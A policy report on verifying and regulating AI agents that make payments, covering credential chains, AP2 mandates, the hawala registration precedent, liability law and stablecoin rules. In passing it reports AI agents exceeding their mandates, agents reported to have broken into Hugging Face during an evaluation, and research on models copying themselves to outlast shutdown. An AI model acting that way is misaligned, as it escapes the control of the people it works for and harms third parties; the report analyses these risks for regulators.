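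### A treasury AI agent with $10,000 a day

Suppose an invented company, Harbour Foods, lets an AI agent pay approved suppliers up to $10,000 a day. Its bank might receive the following data, which combine GLEIF's proposal with some details from AP2.

| Field | Example | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Harbour Foods and its LEI | The vLEI issuer |
| Officer | The chief financial officer's name and role | The vLEI issuer and the company |
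| AI agent | Its public key | The officer |
| Purpose | Payment of supplier invoices | The officer |
| Approved recipients | Three suppliers and their bank accounts | The officer |
| Limit | $10,000 a day | The officer |
| Validity | 1 to 31 December 2026 | The officer |
| Status | Not revoked | The officer, through a revocation record |
| This payment | $4,000 to Northern Packaging, invoice 118 | The AI agent |

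#### It tries to pay $12,000

The AI agent orders a payment of $12,000 to Northern Packaging. Every signature is authentic, but the amount is over the limit, so the bank refuses and the officer has to approve the payment herself.

If the AI agent instead orders three payments of $4,000, each is within the limit but the third takes the total over it, so the bank has to keep a running total. GLEIF therefore distinguishes the credential, which sets out who may act and within what bounds, from a "policy engine" that checks changing facts, such as the day's spending and new sanctions, at the time of payment.

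GLEIF leaves open whether the bank, the payment network, Harbour Foods itself or another party should run the policy engine. If Harbour Foods has accounts at two banks and each bank counts only its own payments, the AI agent could spend $20,000 in a day. A hawala customer can exploit the same gap by splitting a transfer between two shops, though the UAE's central bank could close it with its daily uploads.

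AP2 can't express this daily limit directly. It can cap each payment and set a budget for all payments under a mandate, but the budget never resets. A "daily" setting for repeat payments would restrict the AI agent to one payment a day. The officer could sign a new one-day mandate with a $10,000 budget every morning, which would be tedious but would limit the damage from a theft. Developers can add new kinds of limit to AP2, but a shop or payment company that doesn't recognise one must treat the check as failed.

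#### Someone steals its key

If a thief copies the AI agent's private key and credentials, the bank can't tell his signature from the agent's, but the mandate still limits him to $10,000 a day in payments to the three approved suppliers. That isn't much use to him unless he works with one of the suppliers or can change the account details the bank has for them. Listing the suppliers' bank accounts in the mandate helps guard against changed details, but AP2 identifies a recipient by an ID, a name and sometimes a website.

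At eleven the officer notices an odd payment and revokes the mandate. Whether the bank refuses the next payment depends on how recently it updated its revocation data. GLEIF estimates that a verifier can check a chain of four credentials in about a millisecond if it has stored the keys and revocation data, but needs several seconds if it has to fetch everything again. It thinks AI agents could handle roughly 28 million everyday purchases a day in the United States. Checking that many would take less than one server's capacity with stored data, but thousands of servers if the data had to be fetched each time. Verifiers will therefore rely on stored data, and a stolen key will keep working until they refresh it.

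Theft of the officer's key would be far worse, because the thief could then write a new mandate with his own account as an approved supplier. Requiring a second officer's signature would make this harder. According to GLEIF, the security company Terminal 3 protects the AI agent's key by keeping it in separate, secured hardware. The language model can propose a payment but never has access to the key.

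#### The company is a shell

Now suppose Harbour Foods has no real business. Its hidden owner has appointed a nominee as chief financial officer and also secretly owns the three suppliers. The AI agent moves the owner's money among them in payments of $9,000.

None of the technical checks catches this. The company exists and has a valid LEI, the officer holds her post and signed the mandate, and the payments are within the limit. An LEI record identifies a company and may identify its parent companies, but it doesn't name the individual who ultimately owns them.

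Only ordinary customer due diligence could expose the owner. The bank would have to identify the beneficial owner or notice that a food company appears to buy no food. FATF's 2022 review suggests that few countries make owners easy to find. The signatures might help the shell company, because a bank employee who sees a complete and valid chain may ask fewer questions.

### What each signature proves

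The Harbour Foods cases turn out differently because each link in the chain proves something narrow.

| Link | What it proves | What it doesn't prove |
|---|---|---|
| The AI agent's signature | Someone or something used this key to approve this payment | Who used the key, or which software was running |
| The mandate | Someone with the officer's key approved these limits | That the AI agent understood its instructions |
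| The officer's credential | An issuer confirmed the officer's identity and role | That the officer controls the company |
| The company's vLEI | The company exists and the credential belongs to it | Who owns the company, or where its money came from |

The AI agent may also misunderstand its instructions without breaking any limit. For example, if Northern Packaging sends a reminder for an invoice that Harbour Foods has already paid, the AI agent might pay it again. The second payment would be within the limits because it goes to an approved supplier for an approved purpose. To reduce such errors, AP2 has the AI agent restate its task to the user, who must approve that version. This is good evidence of what the user agreed to, but the AI agent can still misapply the instructions later.

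The software may also change after the officer signs. If the AI agent's developer replaces the underlying model in February, the key and mandate from January may still work. GLEIF lists this as an unsolved problem, because nobody can yet show that the AI agent making a payment has the configuration the officer authorised.

### Has the bank already checked the human?

These schemes verify an AI agent and its mandate, but most don't verify the human behind it. Andrew Shikiar, who heads the FIDO Alliance, wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that when an AI agent starts a transaction, it remains unresolved "who or what is really on the other end" and how anyone would confirm it. His organisation now develops AP2, which leaves the identity check to the credential's issuer or the AI agent's provider. Of the designs described here, only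 GLEIF's would name a person, and that person could be a nominee.

Supporters can reply that the account provider has already checked the user's identity. Putting the user's name in every mandate would give the bank no new information and would expose their personal data to every shop the AI agent visits.

This reply is convincing for cards and bank accounts, where the mandate provides evidence of what the customer approved, which banks usually lack. In the earlier example, the shopper's son used his father's standing authorisation to ask for a video game. If the mandate had allowed only groceries, the shop should have refused the purchase. If it had allowed anything under $300, it would at least show that the father had agreed to broad terms.

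The reply doesn't work for a self-hosted wallet, because there is no bank to ask who owns it. AP2 is open to any payment method, so the same kind of mandate can accompany a card payment or a stablecoin payment. But if nobody has identified the signer, the mandate records precisely what that person wanted without showing who they are. Pooled accounts are also a problem, because the bank has checked the platform but not its customers.

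One way to fill this gap is to have people sign mandates with an official identity. The European Union's digital identity wallets will let people prove who they are from a phone. McConvey (2026) reports in *EUDI Wallet provides baseline target for standards to enable agentic commerce* that FIDO and WE BUILD, a European consortium, see these wallets as a foundation for trust in AI agents. A mandate signed this way could lead to a named person even if the payment came from a self-hosted wallet. But the work is at an early stage. According to GLEIF, a paper WE BUILD published in February 2026 didn't set out a specific design for AI agents' credentials. The seller would also have to ask for the mandate, and the user might reveal only that he has a valid identity, without giving his name.

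### Mandates and the travel rule

The receiving institution learns who is paying from the information sent under the travel rule, and what the payer has allowed from a mandate.

| Information | Travel rule | AP2 payment mandate | GLEIF's proposal | Basic x402 payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payer's name | Yes | No | Company and officer | No |
| Payer's account | Account or reference number | Card or other instrument | The payment provider has it | Wallet address |
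| Payer's address or date of birth | Often | No | Company's address, through its LEI record | No |
| Recipient's name | Yes | Yes | If the mandate lists recipients | No |
| What the payer authorised | No | Yes | Yes | This payment only |
| The AI agent's key | No | Yes, if the user is absent | Yes | Only as the wallet's key |

A mandate therefore can't replace the travel rule's data. If Harbour Foods' AI agent ordered a bank transfer abroad with an AP2 mandate, the bank would still have to add the company's name and other details from its own files, which it could do easily because it has already identified the company. The travel-rule data also wouldn't show that an AI agent had ordered the transfer or that the officer had capped it at $10,000.

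The data also go to different places. Under the travel rule, information about the payer moves from one financial institution to the next. AP2 deliberately splits the data so that the shop sees what the AI agent may buy, the payment companies see what it may spend, and each gets only what it needs. In a dispute, the parties can match the two mandates because both contain the same code for the basket. But AP2 doesn't yet have an automated way to retrieve the checkout mandate. An investigator would presumably have to request the files from several companies and the person's name from another.

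### Results so far

No one seems to have published results yet on how reliably any of these schemes identifies the person behind a payment. Visa and Mastercard have processed payments by AI agents in live use since December 2025, according to GLEIF. Those payments show that their systems can complete purchases, but not how often shops link an AI agent to the right consumer or how often a stolen key is accepted. AP2's sample programs use imitation payment providers, so they show how the messages fit together without moving any money.

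GLEIF describes two pilots, both still concepts. In the first, a treasury AI agent much like the one at Harbour Foods would pay suppliers. This pilot would test whether the policy engine can work separately from the credential issuer, whether the same authority works across different payment systems, and whether the records satisfy compliance staff. It would not cover AI agents that delegate to other AI agents. In the second, AI agents would verify a seller's identity and then buy signed data for credit and sanctions checks, using payments compatible with x402.

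Neither plan includes a test with a shell company or a dishonest officer. A pilot could include one fairly cheaply. The organisers could set up some payments with hidden owners, mix them with ordinary ones, and ask investigators to name the person behind each payment using only the records the scheme produced.

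## What follows from an AI agent's lack of legal personhood?

Registration gives a supervisor someone it can hold to the rules. The hawaladar in Dubai applied in his own name, guaranteed his customers' transfers and can lose his shop. Lawyers call anyone who can hold rights and duties a legal person, which includes humans and companies but not AI agents.

| What the rules rely on | The hawaladar | An AI agent |
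|---|---|---|
| An applicant | Signs the form and shows a clean record | Can fill in the form, but only for somebody else |
| Answers to an inspector | Risks punishment if he lies | Produces answers, with no penalty if they are false |
| A fine | Pays from his own money | Has no money of its own |
| Prison | Up to five years in the United States | Impossible |
| Loss of the right to trade | Loses his livelihood | The operator can start another copy |

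An authority could order someone to delete an AI agent, but that would be closer to seizing a hawala broker's ledger than to punishing the broker. At the June roundtable on AI payments, some participants thought that any way of "punishing" an AI agent would have to differ from how the law punishes human agents.

### Owning money, making contracts and opening accounts

Under existing law, an AI agent can't own assets, make contracts in its own name or bear liability, according to Clifford Chance's notes from the roundtable. It can't be a bank's customer either, so any account it uses belongs to somebody else.

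Software can hold the key to a crypto wallet without anyone's permission, but holding the key isn't the same as owning the money. If a developer puts $20 of USDC into a wallet and gives an AI agent the key, the developer still owns the $20, much as a shopkeeper owns the cash in a till that the clerk can open. The notes describe a harder case, in which a blockchain records a payment between two addresses that don't belong to any legal person. The law wouldn't recognise that payment, so the blockchain and the courts could have records of ownership that can't be reconciled.

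Contracts are easier, because lawmakers dealt with automated ordering in the 1990s. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every American state has adopted, allows two programs to form a contract that binds the people who used them, even if no human reviewed the terms. The drafters reasoned that a program is a tool and that whoever uses a tool is responsible for the results. A federal law of 2000 also protects contracts made by software, if the software's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind.

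Agency law, the body of rules on acting for someone else, leads to the same conclusion. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of American case law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, so a program can't be an agent in the legal sense. If Harbour Foods' AI agent orders 500 boxes from Northern Packaging, the order is legally Harbour Foods' own.

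Some participants at the roundtable still saw a gap, because no legally recognised framework exists for delegating payment authority to an AI agent. This is consistent with the older statutes, which settle whether Harbour Foods owes money for the boxes but not whether its bank was right to accept the AI agent's instruction to pay.

### Does this defeat the precedent?

A sceptic could argue that a register of AI agents would be like a register of hawaladars' telephones, because it might be accurate and still not change anyone's behaviour. Customer checks are tedious and lose brokers customers, so brokers do them mainly because they fear losing their certificates or going to prison. An AI agent is not a legal person and has nothing to lose.

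Hawala registration has always applied to the person carrying on the business, not to equipment such as a telephone or ledger. Banks already use software to screen customers and block payments, and the bank holds the licence. If an operator replaces a clerk with an AI agent, the duties can stay with the operator.

Courts have been reluctant to treat an AI system as responsible separately from the company that uses it. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a customer had relied on a chatbot's wrong advice about claiming a bereavement discount. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and made the airline pay. The sum was only a few hundred dollars, and a small-claims tribunal doesn't bind other courts, but a financial regulator is unlikely to be more lenient.

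The sceptic's objection therefore applies only to a register that lists software without the people who run it. But this holds only if somebody is running the AI agent and the law can connect that person to what it did.

### The AI agent exceeds its mandate

Participants at the roundtable gave the example of a shopper who sets a limit of £200 and an AI agent that finds the product for £202. They thought that shops would have to decide how far to let AI agents go beyond their mandates.

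With a human assistant, the answer would depend on what the shop could reasonably believe. Under the rule of apparent authority, the shopper would have to pay if they had led the shop to think the assistant was allowed to spend more. Otherwise, the shop could usually claim against the assistant for pretending to have permission.

A court could apply much the same reasoning to an AI agent. A shop that had received a mandate with the £200 limit could hardly claim to have been misled. It would have a better case if it had seen only a valid card token. Under the United Nations' 2024 model law on automated contracting, a party similarly can't rely on an automated action if it knew or should have known that the other side couldn't reasonably have expected it. But the shop has no claim against the AI agent, so the shopper, the shop or the operator has to bear the loss.

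Davidovic and Tourpe write that when an AI agent acts for a principal, liability depends partly on whether the agent stayed within its authority. They add that both principals and agents may be liable. When the agent is software, "agents" would have to mean the companies that supply or run it.

An AI agent could also involve its principal in a regulated business by accident. Suppose Harbour Foods tells its treasury AI agent to earn something on idle cash, and the AI agent starts charging other companies to forward their payments. Harbour Foods never decided to become a money transmitter, but it now has customers it hasn't identified. A supervisor would probably care less about the company's intent than about whether it stopped the transfers once it found out.

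An operator can't easily defend itself by saying that its AI agent acted unexpectedly. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that published incidents have made it foreseeable that AI agents will exceed their instructions. In negligence law, only the kind of harm has to be foreseeable, not the exact way it happens, so an AI agent's unpredictability is part of the risk its deployer accepts. They think a responsible director therefore couldn't approve an AI agent without limits on its authority and a way to revoke that authority.

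On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI, not its AI agents, after the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state alleges that the company developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety. The break-in did not involve a money transfer, and the court has yet to decide whether OpenAI is liable.

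### The principal, operator and developer are different parties

Suppose a bookkeeping service collects money from its subscribers, such as small businesses, and lets an AI agent pay their bills. The agent runs on a model from a separate AI laboratory. It accepts $30,000 from a new subscriber without checking who he is and sends the money abroad.

For registration, the bookkeeping service, like the platform that pooled its customers' money, fairly clearly has to check the new subscriber. The laboratory supplies a component, much as a telephone company does for a hawaladar. The service can hire someone else to do the checks, but under FATF's standards it remains responsible for them.

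Who owes compensation is less clear. The service may blame the model, and the laboratory may blame the service's instructions. Their contract can divide the loss between them but doesn't bind a stranger whose money went missing. Blycha and colleagues say current protocols can establish that an AI agent had technical permission to act, but not who bears legal responsibility for it. They leave open whether deployers should be strictly liable, meaning liable even if they weren't careless. They warn that strict liability could discourage people from using AI agents unless deployers had a practical way to manage and insure the risk.

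A supplier that takes over a decision its customers used to make may share their legal duties. In *Mobley v Workday* (2024), an American court let a job applicant pursue a claim that a company supplying AI screening tools had acted as the employers' agent. The alleged agent was the company, not its software, and the court did not decide whether the claim was true.

The reply therefore still holds when several parties are involved, because a supervisor can start with whoever takes in other people's money. The law is less settled when nobody does, as when a business uses an AI agent to move its own money and a defective model sends that money to the wrong place.

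### Who knew that the money was dirty?

Money laundering offences usually depend on what the defendant knew. American prosecutors generally have to prove that the defendant knew the money came from a crime, while in Britain suspicion can be enough. Under FATF standards, courts can infer knowledge from the circumstances, so a hawaladar who accepts bags of cash at midnight from a customer using three different names can't escape liability simply by denying that he knew.

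Suppose an AI agent that forwards payments writes in its log that a series of transfers looks like stolen money, then completes them, and nobody reads the log. If a clerk had done the same, a court could convict the clerk. It might also treat the employer as knowing, because the law generally attributes an employee's knowledge to the company. An AI agent isn't an employee or a legal agent, so it is unclear whether it has any knowledge that a court could attribute to the company.

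Davidovic and Tourpe describe this as a general weakness of liability rules, which assume human intent and a direct link between a person's act and its result. A court could still ask what the operator knew. Under the American doctrine of wilful blindness, a person who believes that something is very probably true and deliberately avoids confirming it counts as knowing it. That would cover an operator who switched off the log because he feared what it would show, but not one who never opened it out of carelessness.

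In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court had to decide which person's knowledge counted when a program made the trades. After a fault at a crypto exchange, a trading program sold ether at about 250 times the market price. The exchange reversed the trades, arguing that the seller must have known they were a mistake. The court looked at what the programmer knew when he wrote the program and up to the time of the trades. He hadn't foreseen that anyone would trade by mistake, so the exchange lost.

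That approach suited a program that always did the same thing in the same circumstances, as the judges stressed. It works less well for an AI agent, because a developer who tells one to "find profitable transfers" may have no particular transfer in mind and may not be able to predict what the agent will do.

Registration duties depend much less on guilty knowledge. As with an unlicensed hawaladar, prosecutors don't have to prove that the operator of a money transmitting AI agent knew that the state required a licence. A supervisor can also fine a registered operator for failing to check customers without showing that any of their money was dirty. In both the United States and Britain, even the duty to report suspicions covers some things that a firm only had reason to suspect, so the ignored log could be evidence against the operator. In this respect the hawala approach suits AI agents better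 than the laundering offences do, though only when the operator is running a money business.

### Ooki DAO: holding the members answerable

The closest court decisions on software with no obvious owner come from crypto. A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) is a group that makes decisions through software on a blockchain, usually by a vote of token holders.

The company bZeroX ran a platform where people could bet on the prices of cryptocurrencies. It had administrator keys that let it change the code, suspend trading and direct the funds. In August 2021 it transferred control to a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), later renamed Ooki DAO. The platform kept collecting fees, but it never registered with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American derivatives regulator, or checked its customers' identities. The CFTC alleged that the founders thought the transfer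 would put the platform beyond regulators' reach.

The CFTC sued the DAO itself in September 2022. It first delivered the legal papers through the DAO's online help chat and discussion forum, and nobody came to court. The US District Court for the Northern District of California held in its *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (2023) that the DAO was an unincorporated association and therefore a "person" under the Commodity Exchange Act. The judge penalized the DAO $643,542, banned it from trading and registration, and ordered its website removed (CFTC, 2023).

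That judgment was against the group, but a separate CFTC order held the founders responsible, both because they had controlled the company and because they were members of the DAO. Ifrah Law's *CFTC wins suit against DAO with potential broad implications for DAO ecosystem* quotes the order's test for membership, under which someone who votes with a token has voluntarily joined the group. People who only held tokens might not meet that test.

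The case is a weak precedent because nobody contested the CFTC's factual allegations, so the judge had to assume they were true. In Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case*, the lawyer Jason Civalleri explains that members might have stayed away because appearing to defend the DAO could have established that they belonged to it and made them personally liable.

Private lawsuits could expose members to greater liability. In an early ruling on whether a claim over the same platform could proceed, a court held that token holders could be partners in a business, according to Goodwin's *Court Holds All DAO Governance Token Holders Can Be Held Responsible* (2023). In theory, each partner would be liable for all the business's debts, however little control they had. The court did not find anyone liable at that stage.

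A later case against Lido DAO, which runs a crypto investment service, raised the question of which token holders count as partners. The law professor Eric Goldman's blog post *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes* finds no clear way to decide this. It also reports that when a company tried to appear in the case, the court asked how the company could appear on behalf of software code.

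If a group of investors launched an AI agent that moved money for strangers, voted on its settings and shared the fees, a court could plausibly treat them the same way. But the Ooki approach requires a group, so it wouldn't help with an AI agent that one person launched and abandoned.

### Tornado Cash: code that nobody can own

Tornado Cash, the mixing service that Roman Storm co-founded, pools deposits from many users and lets them withdraw to new addresses, which hides where the money came from. In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned it, alleging that people had used it to launder more than $7 billion, including more than $455 million stolen by North Korean hackers. Six users sued the Treasury over the sanctions.

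In November 2024 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for the users. The Treasury may block "property" in which a foreign person has an interest, but the court held that the programs that ran the pools weren't property because nobody could own them. More than 1,000 volunteers had taken part in a procedure that permanently removed anyone's ability to change or delete the code. The judges rejected a comparison with a vending machine because a vending machine has an owner who can unplug it. They acknowledged that their ruling left some dangerous technology outside the sanctions law, and said that fixing this was up to Congress.

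The US Department of the Treasury told the trial court in its *Notice* (2025) that it had removed Tornado Cash from the sanctions list on 21 March 2025. A parallel appeal in another circuit ended that summer without a ruling on the question. Levin, McDonald and colleagues point out in *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer* that the Fifth Circuit's decision is narrow. It doesn't explicitly cover programs that somebody can still change and doesn't decide whether Tornado Cash is an "entity" that the Treasury could sanction.

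Most AI agents are like a vending machine in that other people control them. The operator can edit an agent's instructions or switch it off, and the company behind the model can often withdraw it. The stablecoins in an agent's wallet would still be property even if a court decided that the software wasn't.

The ruling didn't protect the people who built the mixer. Prosecutors dropped the allegation that Storm failed to register and relied instead on his knowledge that criminal money was passing through it. The jury convicted him of conspiring to operate an unlicensed money transmitting business but couldn't agree on separate charges of conspiring to launder money and evade sanctions. In May 2024, a Dutch court convicted another developer, Alexey Pertsev, of money laundering and sentenced him to more than five years in prison, which he appealed. The court held the makers responsible for how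 their software worked.

The law is clearer about someone who runs a service day to day. Roman Sterlingov operated Bitcoin Fog, an older mixer. In September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld his conviction, finding the forensic evidence linking him to the service reliable enough, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*.

### Nobody has controlled it since launch

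Suppose a programmer gives an AI agent a wallet and tells it to run a transfer service and pay for its own computing. He then destroys his copies of the passwords, and a year later the agent is still forwarding money.

Prosecutors could charge the person who launched the AI agent over the launch itself, because he chose its instructions and supplied its first money. Storm's and Pertsev's cases suggest that a court might not accept that the software acted alone after that. Prosecutors would still have to prove that he had whatever knowledge the offence required while he was involved, which would be difficult if the AI agent found its criminal customers months after he left.

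Customer checks are a continuing duty, though, and punishing the programmer wouldn't get future customers checked, because he can no longer check them and nobody has taken his place. A supervisor could try to cut off the AI agent's computing or ask a stablecoin issuer to freeze its wallet, but neither measure would identify a sender. The comparison with hawala fails in this case, because a hawala shop closes when the last person who runs it leaves.

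Such cases are probably rare for now. But Blycha and colleagues cite October 2026 research by the AI company Anthropic suggesting that AI models may be able to copy themselves without access to a data centre. If an AI agent could do that and earn enough to keep running, shutting down one computer might not stop it.

### Giving the AI agent a company

One proposed remedy is to give the AI agent a legal form. In the simplest version, which is already lawful, a person sets up a company that owns the wallet and uses the AI agent. The company can register as a money transmitter, make contracts and pay fines, and a supervisor can question its owners and managers.

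In the 2010s, the American law professor Shawn Bayern proposed a way to give a program effective control of a legal person with no human members. A founder creates a limited liability company whose operating agreement commits it to follow the program's decisions, and then gives up his membership. Many state laws dissolve a company that has had no members for some time, but Bayern argued that careful drafting could avoid this.

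Wyoming, Tennessee and Utah have passed laws that give DAOs a recognised company form. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* discusses legislation that requires a DAO's programs to "be capable of upgrade or amendment", and warns that this may bring the programs back within reach of sanctions. The requirement is a drawback for developers who wanted to avoid sanctions, but it also means that somebody can still change the program, and a supervisor can tell them to do so.

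#### Registered objects and electronic persons

Blycha and colleagues would register an AI agent as a legal object, rather than a legal person, and tie it to one or more identified legal persons. A machine-readable legal instrument would set the agent's authority, software would check each act against that instrument, and the responsible person could revoke the authority. Ship registration similarly connects a ship to an owner without giving the ship duties. The proposal is still a design, and the paper lists practical testing among the open questions.

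A more far-reaching option is to give AI agents limited legal personhood. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic person" for the most sophisticated robots. Robots with this status would have to make good any damage they caused. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea, and by 2020 the Parliament no longer supported it. Idaho and Utah now have laws against granting AI legal personhood.

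Supporters can argue that a limited legal status for AI agents would give victims something to sue, especially if the agent had to hold money or insurance. That would help them recover losses from a £202 purchase or a misdirected payment, but it would do little to show who was behind the agent. An operator could also provide the insurance without any change in the agent's status.

#### Could the shell hide the principal?

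A shell company could make it harder to identify who is behind an AI agent. Suppose a criminal puts $500 into a new company, has it run a transfer service through an AI agent and withdraws the profits every night. If the supervisor fines the company $1 million, it may recover only $500. The supervisor's records would show a real company and a working AI agent, but perhaps only a nominee's name instead of the criminal's.

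The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki made a broader version of this objection in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018). He argued that companies controlled by algorithms would be especially attractive to criminals and hard to deter, since they can't be imprisoned. The owners of some American shell companies have also become harder to identify. A law passed in 2021 required many companies to report their real owners to FinCEN, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States.

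The same problem could weaken Blycha and colleagues' proposal. A company is a legal person, so an AI agent tied to "an identified legal person" could be tied to Harbour Foods, with its nominee finance chief and hidden owner. Under the UAE's rules, a hawala provider has to trace a customer company's ownership back to individuals. A shell for an AI agent would need at least that rule, and somebody would have to verify the names.

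## What if the person running the AI agent is anonymous?

An unregistered hawala broker needs a place to meet customers, cash to pay them and usually a bank account, so police have somewhere to start. They have found such brokers through advertisements, tip-offs and bank reports. Police may have none of these leads when they look for the person behind an AI agent. That person can download a model, run it on a rented server, give it the key to a self-hosted wallet and delete the model ten minutes later.

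| | Unregistered hawaladar | Hidden operator of an AI agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical presence | Someone has to take in or hand over cash | Nobody has to meet anybody | Kind |
| Customers | Strangers must be able to find him | Needs none if the AI agent spends only his own money | Kind |
| Records | A private ledger, which he can burn | A permanent public list of payments between addresses | Kind, and it helps investigators |
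| Bank account | Usually needs one to settle | May need one only to buy or sell crypto | Degree |
| Lifespan | Often years, because trade depends on reputation | Years or minutes | Degree |
| Location | Often two countries | Operator, server and recipient may be in three | Degree |

An anonymous operator is hard to find mainly because an AI agent has no physical presence. Neighbours can report a hawaladar who hands out banknotes, but they can't see payments from a self-hosted wallet. This difference is smaller for hawaladars who now work through messaging apps and stablecoins. An AI agent that forwards strangers' money also has to advertise, so an investigator can pose as a customer. A test payment would reveal a wallet address but not the person behind it.

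Running an AI agent only briefly hides its operator less than one might expect, because the blockchain keeps a record of the payments after the operator deletes the software. In February 2025, North Korean hackers stole about $1.46 billion in crypto and moved it through more than 125,000 wallets, according to FATF's *Targeted Report on Stablecoins and Unhosted Wallets* (2026). The FBI publicly blamed North Korea within a week. But few thefts get that much attention, and linking a theft to a state's hackers is easier than identifying the person who used a particular wallet.

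### The rules for crypto firms

FATF has already tried to apply the hawala approach to money that people can move without a broker. In June 2019 it adopted detailed rules for virtual asset service providers (VASPs), which now have much the same duties as registered hawaladars, including the travel rule.

Suppose a developer buys $2,000 of USDC at an exchange. What anyone has to find out depends on where the money goes next.

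| Transfer | Who has duties | What they must collect |
|---|---|---|
| From one exchange to another | Both exchanges | Details of payer and recipient, which travel with the payment |
| From an exchange to a self-hosted wallet | The exchange | The same details, which it has to get from its own customer |
| From one self-hosted wallet to another | Nobody | Nothing |

FATF explains the last row by saying that its standards generally place obligations on intermediaries, not individuals, with a few exceptions such as sanctions. The developer who pays a data seller from his own wallet is therefore much like someone who pays a friend in cash. FATF never asked the construction worker in Dubai to register either, but he had to send his money through a hawaladar, whereas with a self-hosted wallet he could send it himself.

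Even where a firm is involved, enforcement lags behind the law. In its July update, FATF (2026) reported that 91 of 109 responding jurisdictions had passed a travel rule for crypto firms. That is 83%, up from 73% a year earlier, partly because fewer jurisdictions answered the question. Fifty-five of those 91 had yet to issue a finding or take any other supervisory or enforcement action over the rule, which FATF suggests is because many of the laws are new.

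The survey relies on what governments say about themselves, and FATF's own assessments are harsher. Only 43 of 149 assessed jurisdictions met or mostly met its requirement on customer checks and other preventive measures, which includes the travel rule. 62 met or mostly met its requirement on finding people who run crypto businesses without a licence. The assessments can be several years old, so they miss some recent progress. Still, the pattern resembles hawala in 2013, when most countries had rules but few supervised hawala well.

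Governments are also banning crypto firms, as many did with hawala. The share of respondents that wholly or partly prohibit these firms rose from 11% in 2023 to 23% in 2026. A ban removes the firms that would have checked customers, but people can still download a crypto wallet.

### Buying crypto and cashing out

An anonymous operator may still have to deal with firms that know who he is. The most useful firm for identifying him is probably the exchange where he converts ordinary money to crypto or back. A licensed exchange has his name, a copy of his identity document, usually his bank details, and the address it sent his tokens to.

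Some countries ask for more when a self-hosted wallet is involved. In the EU, if a customer moves more than €1,000 to or from one, the exchange must assess whether the customer controls that wallet. FATF reports that Singapore expects firms to take similar steps, which may include allowing transfers only to the customer's own wallets. These checks link a name to an address only at the time they are made. The customer can later give the key to another person or to an AI agent, and the blockchain won't record the handover.

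Investigators can also trace tokens from a suspicious wallet to a likely cash-out point, set alerts on addresses, and combine the results with ordinary detective work, according to FATF. In one Singapore case, a licensed firm found that two wallets it held had received $5.9 million and $250,000 from an outside wallet, which had earlier received $200,000 from a wallet linked to terrorist financing. The police could therefore ask the firm about the customers with those two wallets. But most of the money must have come from elsewhere, and a link two transfers back doesn't show that either customer knew about it.

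The blockchain trail can also end before it reaches an identified person. Two customers of the same exchange can pay each other without a blockchain transaction, because the exchange only updates its own ledger. If the exchange is unlicensed, it may not have identified either customer. Informal brokers also buy and sell stablecoins for cash, a trade that closely resembles hawala. FATF notes that the firms selling tracing tools use different categories, so their results are hard to compare.

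An operator whose AI agent earns and spends the same tokens avoids exchanges. FATF reports cases of criminals buying prohibited goods directly with stablecoins, but it says data on wider use of this kind is limited, so we don't know how many operators the exchanges would miss.

### Companies that issue stablecoins

Many stablecoin issuers can freeze tokens that they aren't holding for anyone, because the program that controls the tokens on the blockchain includes a function that blocks an address. If the police show that an AI agent's wallet contains $50,000 of stolen USDC, the issuer can freeze it without knowing whose wallet it is. An honest owner would then have a strong reason to come forward, but a thief would probably abandon the money. Freezing is therefore better for stopping a payment than for finding out who made it.

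FATF calls a stablecoin issuer's dealings with its direct customers, mostly exchanges and other institutions, the *primary market*. Everyone who gets the tokens later is in the *secondary market*, where the issuer can see every address and balance but no names. Most criminal use happens in the secondary market. FATF cites a Chainalysis estimate that stablecoins made up 84% of the $154 billion in illicit crypto transactions in 2025. The estimate does not measure what share of stablecoin payments are criminal.

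American regulators have proposed to leave most stablecoin holders unidentified. Under an April proposal described in FinCEN's *Fact Sheet* (2026), issuers would have to be able to block and freeze illegal transactions in the primary and secondary markets, but would not have to report suspicious transactions in the secondary market. They wouldn't have to monitor that market for suspicious activity either, according to the law firm Sidley. In June, FinCEN and the banking agencies proposed to limit identity checks to an issuer's direct customers, and called it unfeasible to require checks on every holder (Sanneh, 2026, *Treasury, agencies propose KYC rule for stablecoin issuers*).

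The GENIUS Act takes effect on 18 January 2027. In October the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, finished its rules under the act except those on money laundering and sanctions, which it left to a separate rulemaking, according to *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026). FATF would go further than the April proposal and wants countries to consider making issuers monitor where their tokens go and how people use them.

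#### Tokens that only identified people can hold

An issuer could in principle require every holder to be identified. With an *allow-list*, the token's program rejects any transfer unless both addresses are on a list of approved wallets. FATF describes a planned Swiss franc stablecoin that would work this way, with banks or crypto firms verifying the owner of each self-hosted wallet before adding it to the list. An AI agent could still use that stablecoin to buy data for a tenth of a cent, but only from a wallet whose owner had been checked.

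Most issuers use a *deny-list* instead, which lets everyone transact except the addresses on it. A deny-list is cheaper and more open, but it works only after someone has identified a wallet as suspicious, and the owner can make another in seconds. An allow-list would avoid this problem but turn away anyone who hasn't gone through a check. FATF accepts that an allow-list may drive out people who want privacy. Hong Kong lets issuers begin with an allow-list but expects them to explain how they would manage the risks if they later widened access.

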